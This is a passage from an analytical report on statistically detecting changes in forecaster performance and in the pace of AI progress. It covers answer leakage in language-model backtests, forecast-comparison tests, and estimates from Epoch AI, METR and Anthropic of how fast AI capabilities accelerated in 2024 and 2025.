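Changes in different domains can also have the same cause. A pandemic changes unemployment, air travel and school attendance within weeks, and a forecaster who sees it coming will be early on all of them. Suppose 100 changes come in ten groups of ten, and one forecaster's lead over another has a correlation of 0.5 between changes in the same group. Those changes carry as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18, independent ones.

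### How a replay gives language models the answer

A language model's training data may include the outcome it is asked to forecast. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leaked forecast as a weighted average of the honest forecast and the outcome. If the outcome has weight *w*, the error is multiplied by 1 − *w* and the Brier score by (1 − *w*)². For example, an honest forecast of 20% on a question that resolves yes scores 0.64. If *w* is one half, the forecast becomes 60% and the score falls to 0.16, so a weight of one half gives three quarters of the possible improvement.

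Leaks therefore help a model most on surprising outcomes, and regime changes are usually surprising. In this example, the model would forecast 60% from the first day, so an alarm set at 50% would already be active when the regime changed. A leak that barely affects a model's average score over calm questions could make the model look like an excellent detector.

Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that the second copy's text omitted the outcomes from reports of how forecasting questions had turned out. With one report per question, the first copy's Brier score was about 0.01 better than the second's, and with 64 reports it was 0.063 better. At 64 reports, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

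The usual check for leaked answers compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable, because a model can legitimately have more information about the months near its cutoff. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the cutoff, so the answers could not have leaked. The check still suggested leaks in four of the five. It can also miss real leaks, so similar scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that there was none.

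They recommend either looking for a sudden jump at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, or comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers. GPT-5.5's advantage over forecasts that earlier GPT models had made in real time fell by 0.078 on the Brier scale at its cutoff in December 2025, which suggests a leak. The tests found no significant leak in the other models, but they could easily have missed one smaller than about 0.05. The gap between the best and worst models in the study by Bosse and colleagues was smaller than that.

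Stated cutoffs can also be wrong. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November. The model then described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November, though it may have guessed the date from earlier reports of the plans. A model's release date is a safer limit on what it knows, unless the company later adds news to the model's instructions.

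Web search can also leak later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on about 390 old Metaculus questions, using date filters to exclude anything published after each question opened. Google still returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of the questions, and a page that gave the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A model had a Brier score of 0.108 when it read the pages with the worst leaks and 0.242 when it read only pages without leaks.

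Some of the pages had an old publication date but later updates. Others had a sidebar with links to recent news. Readers can also infer an outcome from what a page omits. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, they can infer the answer to a question about a war before 2024.

Even clean pages can leak information through their ranking. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. The choice of questions can also leak information. If a judge in 2025 replays an already resolved question about whether there will be a civil war by 2036, the answer must be yes. Judges should therefore use only questions whose answers could be confirmed by now, whatever those answers turned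 out to be.

Developers usually respond to leaks by filtering search results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that, after filtering, 21 of the 1,377 search results its forecaster saw (1.5%) contained leaks. If leaks were spread at random, a forecaster that reads 30 results on a question would still have about a 36% chance of seeing at least one. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that checks the evidence a model cites, flags anything from after the cutoff and asks for a new forecast without it. This can catch only leaks the model writes down.

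El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen copy of the web instead. This keeps a model from finding the outcome by searching, but the model may still have learned it in training. The safest test is therefore to forecast events that have not happened yet, though the judge then has to wait for regime changes again.

### Testing a difference in scores

The standard test for comparing two forecasters' scores is the Diebold–Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives a version for forecasts made *h* periods ahead:

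1. In each period, subtract one forecaster's score from the other's to get a difference *d*.
2. Average the *n* differences to get *d̄*.
3. Calculate the variance of the differences, *γ*₀, and their covariances with the differences one period earlier, two periods earlier and so on, up to *h* − 1 periods.
4. Divide the average by its standard error: DM = *d̄* / √[(*γ*₀ + 2*γ*₁ + … + 2*γ*ₕ₋₁)/*n*].
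5. For small samples, multiply by √[(*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*)/*n*] and compare the result with Student's *t* distribution. In large samples, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

With 40 monthly forecasts made a year ahead, the correction in step 5 reduces a test statistic of 2.5 to 1.8, which is not significant.

Treating the days of one question as independent gives false confidence. B's 18 late days were one mistake about a single change, but if a judge compares A and B on the changed question's 100 days and leaves out the covariances, the result is 3.9, which looks like overwhelming evidence that A is better. Using one average difference for each of the five questions gives 1.0.

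The covariances correct for correlation between score differences only if they extend far enough back. Lerch and colleagues note that stopping at *h* − 1 periods is right for ideal forecasts, but a forecaster who is slow to notice a change makes the same error day after day, so the correlations can last much longer. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) found that the test can be seriously misleading when the differences are strongly correlated over time. The safest approach is to use one score difference per question, or one per group of questions with a common cause.

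The Diebold–Mariano test can also miss real differences. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) proves that if two forecasters differ in only one period, the test statistic approaches 1 in absolute value as the difference grows. This is because the difference raises the standard error in proportion to the average, so a forecaster who does better only in a single disaster can never pass the test, however much better they do. In the paper's data, the test favoured professional forecasts of US output over a simple assumption of no growth, but not when the sample included the quarters around the COVID-19 slump.

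One recommendation is to test unusual episodes separately. If the judge knows in advance which period was unusual, they can check whether the difference between the forecasters' scores in that period is larger than 95% of the differences in ordinary periods. That would show that one forecaster really did much better in the episode, but not that they would do better in the next one.

### When the better forecaster changes

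A forecaster can be better in one regime and worse in another, which an average over the whole period would hide. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) describes how surveys of professional forecasters underestimated the severity of the 2007–09 recession more than the Federal Reserve did. After the crisis, the Federal Reserve overestimated the recovery more.

Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed the fluctuation test for such cases:

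1. Choose a window length in advance, such as 30% of the record.
2. Slide the window along the record. At each position, average the score differences, multiply by the square root of the number of periods in the window, and divide by the long-run standard deviation of the differences over the whole record.
3. Take the largest result, ignoring its sign.
4. Compare it with a threshold that allows for the many windows tried. For a window of 30%, the threshold is about 3, not 1.96.

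This test suits differences that last for years. Iacone and colleagues show that, for brief episodes, it has the same weakness as the Diebold–Mariano test, and that very short windows produce too many false results. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) reports Martins and Perron's finding that, beyond some point, the test can become less likely to detect a difference as the difference grows.

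### Checking the results as they arrive

Judges usually check the results before the record is complete. A judge who runs an ordinary 5% test after each tenth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of falsely finding a difference between equally good forecasters.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives a method that stays valid however often the judge looks. It draws a band around the running average of the score differences, wide enough that the true average has a 95% chance of staying inside it the whole time. The judge can stop as soon as the band excludes zero. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with several sudden changes, these bands never missed the true average, while ordinary 95% intervals missed it at some point in far more than 5% of runs.

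The bands are wide when there is little data. The simplest version, tuned to be as narrow as possible at a given number of questions, is ±0.68 on the Brier scale after 20 questions and ±0.10 after 1,000. A more refined version adapts to how much the differences vary. Applied to 25,165 baseball games, it showed that betting odds had beaten the website FiveThirtyEight by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 a game.

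The method assumes that the judge learns each outcome before the next forecast. Choe and Ramdas say that building such a band for forecasts made further ahead is still hard, which is a drawback when questions about regime changes stay open for months.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses e-values to check a single forecaster in the same way. An e-value is like the gambler's wealth in the e-detector example, but here the gambler bets that the forecasts are miscalibrated, so a large e-value is evidence of miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster gives every question a 20% chance and the judge suspects that the true chance is 40%. The judge starts at 1, multiplies by 0.4/0.2 = 2 after each yes, and multiplies by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 after each no. The judge can reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as the product reaches 20. For example, five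 yeses and one no give a product of 24.

Checking calibration continuously can also reveal errors that cancel out. If forecasts are too high for half a year and too low for the next half, a single test at the end may not detect either error. But calibration does not measure speed, and a forecaster who always gives the long-run average can pass a calibration test.

### Shared sources and lucky winners

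Forecasters who follow the same source will often raise their alarms on the same day. If ten AI systems all read the same prediction market, their ten alarms count as one piece of evidence. To keep AI systems from scoring well by copying the market, Paleka and colleagues suggest giving them its past prices and measuring how much they improve on those prices.

Picking the best of many forecasters after the event exaggerates that forecaster's skill. Suppose 20 forecasters all have a true average delay of 10 days, with independent, exponentially distributed delays. Over five changes, the fastest would be expected to average about 3.6 days. If a judge tests each of 20 equally good forecasters against a benchmark at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significantly better or worse than the benchmark.

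Bold forecasters are especially likely to rank first. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which a single hidden coin toss sets the probability of every later event at either two thirds or one third. An honest forecaster says 50% every time. Suppose one rival always says two thirds and another always says one third. Each has a 50% chance of beating the honest forecaster, and over a long enough record one of them will almost certainly finish first.

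*Forecasting* (2020) describes a test for this problem, developed by the econometrician Halbert White and later modified by Peter Hansen. The test checks whether the best candidate beats the benchmark by comparing its lead with the lead that the luckiest of equally many unskilled forecasters would have. A simpler approach is to choose the winner on one set of changes and measure its delay on another. Paleka and colleagues add that the forecasts should also start from different dates, so that a lucky guess about one election cannot help a forecaster in both sets.

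## Detecting a change in the pace of AI progress

AI progress seems to have sped up twice in recent years, once in 2024 and once in late 2025 among the models of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Two changes are too few to rank forecasters on, but enough to work out how quickly anyone could have detected them. That depends on which data series a forecaster watches. Each series has one reading per new model and its own sources of error.

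### How the series are built

AI researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark is informative only for a short time, because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI now updates it as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The score of a model on a benchmark is

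score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With *α* = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model three units above scores 95%. Ho and colleagues searched for the values that came closest to 1,324 known scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch's public index uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

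The index becomes less precise as models become too capable for the tests. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from the index on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying where a photo was taken.

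The most serious limit is the small number of readings. Epoch fits its trend only to models that set a record on release, and no model set one between 9 June 2026 and 1 September, when Epoch collected the data. The trend line rose by more than three points in that time. The gap was still within the range Epoch expected, so it was weak evidence of a slowdown.

METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models mostly on software tasks and measures their capability by how long those tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. If progress is steady, the horizon doubles at regular intervals, so researchers plot its logarithm.

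Time horizon estimates become imprecise when models can do nearly all of the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

METR has also changed its set of tasks. Version 1.1 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and METR's post on the revision, *METR Time Horizons*, reports that the estimated pace rose from about 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold. The old figure described the long-run trend and the new one covered models from 2024 and 2025, so comparing them does not reveal how much of the rise came from the new tasks. In November 2026, METR added still longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving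 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A judge can avoid mistaking a change in the tasks for a change in the pace of progress by scoring the same models on the old and new tasks.

Measured progress can also appear to change pace because of the scale used. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but above that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series that improves at a steady pace will seem to speed up as it crosses the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down afterwards.

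Errors in the human times matter less for detecting a change of pace. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a plausible systematic error moved individual horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

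Anthropic computes the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The two indexes share few scores, so they are not directly comparable. The AECI uses more benchmarks than the public index and includes unreleased models, but outsiders cannot check it.

Labs can track progress without benchmarks by measuring pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next word (strictly, each token). If the loss falls by 0.05, the probability the model gives to the right word is typically about 1.05 times as high. Labs can measure the loss on millions of words, so the sampling error is tiny.

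However, under the usual scaling laws, the loss falls more and more slowly even when computing power grows steadily, because each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. Someone who extends a straight line through past losses will therefore see a slowdown when the pace hasn't changed. Comparisons also require testing every model on the same text, which none of them may have trained on. Finally, the loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining.

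### A simulated speed-up

Ho and colleagues tested how soon the index would reveal a sudden acceleration. A typical run went as follows:

1. Create 600 models spread over ten years. Their capabilities follow a straight line, rising 0.35 units a year, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.05. At the start of 2027 the line becomes two, four or eight times as steep.
2. Create 30 benchmarks whose difficulty keeps rising at the old pace.
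3. Test each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and keep the scores between 5% and 95%.
4. Fit the index to the scores, as with real data, and fit a line with one break to the frontier models. The computer also chooses the date of the break.
5. Divide the slope after the break by the slope before it. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, report an acceleration.

With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months when all models accelerated. It detected the change 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

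Noise had the largest effect on detection delay. Raising it eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. This is close to the factor of 4 predicted by the slope-change formula for the shortest achievable delay, in which delay grows with the cube root of the squared noise.

According to the formula, a fourfold speed-up should take about half as long to detect as a twofold one, but in the simulation the method detected it only slightly sooner. One possible reason is that benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old pace. Models that improve eight times as fast soon score above 95% on every benchmark, and the method discards those scores.

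The method was fast but raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. At the average false alarm rate, if one period in five contains a real acceleration and the method catches every one, only about 40% of its alarms will be real.

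The false alarms come largely from measuring the new slope on very little data. Three months after a break, there are about 15 simulated models to measure it with, and the standard error is about 0.18 units a year, half the old slope. For a break date fixed in advance, a ratio above 2 would then turn up by chance about 2.5% of the time, compared with about 14% two months after the break. The method also tries many possible break dates, which makes a high ratio by chance more likely, and it uses only the frontier models among the 15.

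Applied to the real scores, the method put the break in April 2024. The pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, so an alarm rule with the threshold of 2 would have just missed an acceleration that other evidence supports. METR's first time-horizon study found signs that the doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75.

A threshold of 2 is a poor choice for detecting twofold accelerations. If the true ratio is 2 and the estimates are unbiased, about half of the estimates will fall below 2 however much data the judge collects. A lower threshold, such as 1.5, would eventually catch nearly all twofold accelerations but would raise even more false alarms at first.

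### The shortest delay on real data

The slope-change formula gives a longer delay for the real index than the simulation suggests. Suppose that the pace rises from 8 to 15 points a year, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, 12 frontier models come out each year, and one false alarm a decade is acceptable. The average run length *γ* is then 120 models, and the shortest average delay is

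(6 × 2² × ln 120 / (12 × 7²))^(1/3) = 0.58 years,

or about seven months.

These inputs can be checked against Epoch's scores. Before reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, record-setting models had a standard deviation of 2.0 points around their trend line. For reasoning models, it is 1.2. The assumed noise is therefore right for the old regime but too high for the new one. The assumed number of models is too high for both, because only about 5 models a year set records in the old regime and 7.5 in the new one.

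| Inputs | Pace, points a year | Noise | Records a year | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 8 to 15 | 2.0 | 12 | 7.0 months |
| Noise and frequency of the old regime | 6.4 to 14.2 | 2.0 | 5 | 8.1 months |
| Noise and frequency of the new regime | 6.4 to 14.2 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 5.2 months |

The errors in the assumptions partly cancel, and seven months remains a fair estimate of the delay. Only three to seven new models come out in that time, so the exact delay depends heavily on when companies happen to release them.

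Detection was faster in the simulation mainly because all of its models were informative. The simulated and real data both had around 60 models a year and about the same number of scores per model. But every simulated model lay close to the frontier, whereas most real releases are small or cheap models far below it. With 60 readings a year, noise of 0.05 units and a rise from 0.35 to 0.70 units a year, the formula gives a delay of 2.8 months at one false alarm a decade. The simulation's delay of two to three months is therefore about what such dense data allow, although its method raised far more than one false alarm a decade.

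The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the old pace, which is doubtful here. Only ten models define Epoch's old trend, and the first, GPT-4, is 3.2 points above the trend line. Leaving out GPT-4 raises the old pace from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, lowers the ratio of new to old pace from 2.2 to 1.3, and raises the shortest delay to nine months, given the noise and frequency of the new regime. GPT-4 belongs in the trend because the long wait for a better model was a real part of the old regime. But the result depends so much on this one model that it is less certain than one would expect from the number of benchmarks behind it.

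### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for an acceleration without assuming that it had a particular shape. It compared eight curves:

- a single straight line;
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others;
- a line with at most one break, which the BIC decides whether to include;
- five curves that steepen over time, from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

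The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured how well it predicted the models of the next six months, added one more model, and repeated. This is a stricter test than checking a curve's fit to past data, because a flexible curve can fit the noise in that data and still predict badly. They also checked whether dropping one model or a tenth of the record changed which curve predicted best, and whether the results depended on which models counted as the frontier.

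Three of the four measures accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely. The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted it best, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reveal most changes.

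A jump combined with a steeper slope is easier to detect than a steeper slope alone, but harder to identify as a change in pace. On the day the first reasoning models were released, Epoch's new trend line is 4.7 points above the old one, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. With noise of 2 points, two record-setting models are enough to show that something has changed, but not whether the pace has, because a jump followed by the old pace would look the same.

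To tell a jump from a faster pace, a forecaster has to estimate the new slope from the new models alone. With 7.5 records a year and noise of 1.2 points, it takes about 8 months to have an 80% chance of showing that the slope is no longer 6.4. With noise of 2 points, it takes about 11 months. In the first months, a forecaster would have had good evidence that AI had jumped ahead, but announcing that progress had doubled in speed would have been partly a guess.

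Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be continuous, unlike the single sharp break in the simulation. In that case, a judge should measure detection delays from a range of dates, as for any gradual change.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release generally, has a section on the ECI trajectory. Anthropic calculates a slope ratio by picking an earlier model as the breakpoint, fitting one line before it and another after it, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

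The result depended heavily on the breakpoint. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, finds that the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86, when the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the report, gives 4.3 as the highest of Anthropic's ratios. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to human research, not to AI.

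A one-off jump with no change in pace would produce a similar spread of ratios. Anthropic's trend through Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview stood about 5.8 points above it, or five months ahead of the trend. If that gap were entirely a one-off jump, a break at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, would give a ratio of about 3.6, and a break at Opus 4.5, four and a half months before, would give about 2.1. The later break gives a higher ratio because the same jump is spread over less time.

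The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, supported the idea of a jump. Released later that April, it scored only 1.0 point above the old line, within the normal scatter. It did not change the slope ratio, which is calculated only from record-setting models, because it scored below Mythos Preview. An alarm based on records would therefore have left out the best evidence against it.

The analysis suggests that Mythos belonged to a new tier of larger models, in which case the gain might be temporary. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the AECI relative to Epoch's index. Opus 4.7 could not settle the question, because it was a smaller model and any speedup Mythos gave Anthropic's research would take months to reach new models.

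### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

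The public part relies mainly on the AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main figures, each of which compares the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Ratio of new pace to old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
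| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval reflects only the noise in one analysis. Estimates from different analyses span a wider range that reaches almost to 1, so the choice of method contributes at least as much uncertainty as the data. METR would not be surprised by a true ratio of 1.3 or 3.

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's trend is the better measure of real progress. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

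According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the ratio, which is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra concludes that the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed a lower, early-warning threshold. If the chosen analysis is right, an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is strong evidence that the true ratio is above 1, but it cannot show whether the ratio is above 2.

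### Rival explanations

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders have proposed other explanations, which make different predictions about later models.

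#### A one-off jump

Part of the acceleration could be a one-time jump when Anthropic moved to larger models. A jump of 5.8 points in the middle of a year, with no change of pace, would make a line fitted to that year's data about 8.7 points a year too steep. With an old pace of 13.6 points a year, the ratio of new pace to old would be 1.6. This is below METR's 1.9 but inside its interval, so the ratio alone does not rule out a jump with no change of pace.

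The same doubt applies to public scores. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score on Epoch's index rose by 12.9 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22.4 points a year. If the data end one model earlier, at Claude Opus 4.8, the later pace is only 16.4 points a year.

The strongest evidence against a jump alone comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models fit a jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but argues that the internal models do not. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fitted well. The jump and the faster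 pace can therefore both be partly right as explanations, as they were for the first reasoning models.

#### Reasoning training that arrived late

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's acceleration was the same one OpenAI had gone through a year earlier. On Epoch's index, the 2024 break appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company has doubled its pace once, as one would expect if both gained from large-scale reasoning training at different times. If AI assistance had instead caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024.

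This argument explains the timing well, but it depends on few models, as the effect of Claude Fable 5 on Anthropic's pace shows. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic would have gained so late, given that it released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Anthropic may have scaled up reasoning training only later. METR saw internal measures of both pretraining and reasoning training that could settle the question, but Anthropic removed the key figures.

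#### Targeted benchmarks

AI models may be improving fastest on the tasks that benchmarks measure. Reasoning training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and Epoch notes that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in these areas. A model can improve much more at such tasks than at work whose quality is hard to judge.

Ho and colleagues looked for a narrower kind of targeting by comparing benchmarks on which AI companies publish their results with benchmarks on which they do not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published ones, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. The test compared levels of performance in models up to late 2025, so it does not show whether the pace of progress now differs between the two groups of benchmarks.

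METR's new tasks suggest that models are weaker at judgment than at checkable work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are single measurements, so they don't show whether models are improving more slowly at judgment.

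#### AI doing AI research

Cotra calculates that if AI doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Part of AI progress comes from more training compute, which AI assistance does not speed up, so progress from better methods must have sped up two- to threefold. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the amount of work grows, progress on methods rises with the square root of that amount, so researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done.

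Cotra adds that good ideas get harder to find, which raises the current figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain. The similarity of the two figures is encouraging but not conclusive, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the square-root rule is only a rough model. Measuring the gain carefully would test the explanation directly. If researchers were only twice as productive, they would find better methods about 1.4 times as fast, which is too little to double overall progress.

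### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about the models of the next year or two:

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | The old pace resumes at a higher level | Several successive models of the same size, with the compute used to train each |
| Late reasoning training | One lasting acceleration per company and no further rise | Each company's own trend, the date it scaled up reasoning training, and its pretraining loss |
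| Targeted benchmarks | Faster progress only on published or easily checked tests | The pace on new private tests and on judgment tasks, with old models tested too |
| AI doing research | A pace that keeps rising as AI does more of the work | Controlled measurements of research output with and without AI |

Pretraining loss is especially useful for testing the reasoning explanation, because reasoning training happens after pretraining. If a company's benchmark scores accelerate while its loss stays on the old trend, reasoning training is the likelier cause. If the loss also starts falling faster, the cause must be more general, such as better pretraining methods, more compute or AI assistance. Larger models would lower the loss too, but it would return to its old rate of decline once the company stopped making them larger.

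Testing old models again is cheap and would help with the problem of companies targeting particular tests. A new test given only to new models cannot reveal a change of pace, because there are no earlier scores to compare. If testers also give it to ten models from 2024 and 2025, they get a trend on questions that no company could have prepared for. This works best when older models can solve part of the test, because if they all score zero, the results don't show how fast models were improving.

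Further acceleration is the clearest prediction that separates AI research from a one-time gain, but it will take time to detect. Suppose Anthropic's pace rises again, from 29 points a year to 40, with noise of 2 points and eight record-setting models a year. A detector that raises one false alarm a decade would take at least about six months, on average, to detect the change. A forecaster who sees only released models and has to estimate the current pace from a year of them will need longer.

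## How long it took to notice the AI accelerations of 2024 and 2025

The best possible detector would have needed about seven months to notice the acceleration that Epoch's index places in April 2024, according to the slope-change formula. METR reported signs of it after about 11 months and Epoch after about 20. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up again around October 2025. Anthropic published evidence of this after about six months, and METR published its assessment after about 13.

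### The dates, and what happens if they move

METR reported early signs of an acceleration in its first time-horizon study, which *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* dates to March 2025. The warning was tentative because only a handful of models supported it. In late 2025, Epoch AI placed the break in its own index at April 2024, but found a 40% acceleration in METR's series beginning in October 2024. If October is the right date, METR noticed after five months and Epoch after 14.

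Forecasters who relied on these series took longer to adopt the new pace. Todd (2026) explains in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one. He had corrected this by the end of the year. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate software engineering and research, had similarly assumed that time horizons double every 5.5 months, midway between METR's old estimate of seven months and its newer one of four. They moved to 4 and 4.5 months in April 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

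The October 2025 date is less certain because it is only where METR divided the data for its comparison. Another candidate is February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the last model before Mythos Preview. The table gives each delay from two possible dates, April and October 2024 for the earlier acceleration and October 2025 and February 2026 for the later one.

| Acceleration | Declared | By whom, and what | Delay from earlier date | Delay from later date |
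|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | March 2025 | METR: the trend may be faster | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2024 | Late 2025 | Epoch AI: the pace nearly doubled | 20 months | 14 months |
| 2024 | April 2026 | AI Futures Project: horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months | 24 months | 18 months |
| 2025 | April 2026 | Anthropic: slope ratios above 1 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 2025 | August 2026 | Anthropic: research much faster, but not twice as fast | 10 months | 6 months |
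| 2025 | November 2026 | METR: about twice as fast | 13 months | 9 months |

For the 2025 acceleration, suppose that the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, with noise of 2 points, eight record-setting models a year and one false alarm a decade. The shortest achievable delay is then about five months, so Anthropic's delay of six months was close to the limit. But Anthropic's April ratios ranged widely. The company also credited human research for the speed-up, so the April figures were not an alarm if the change to detect is an acceleration caused by AI.

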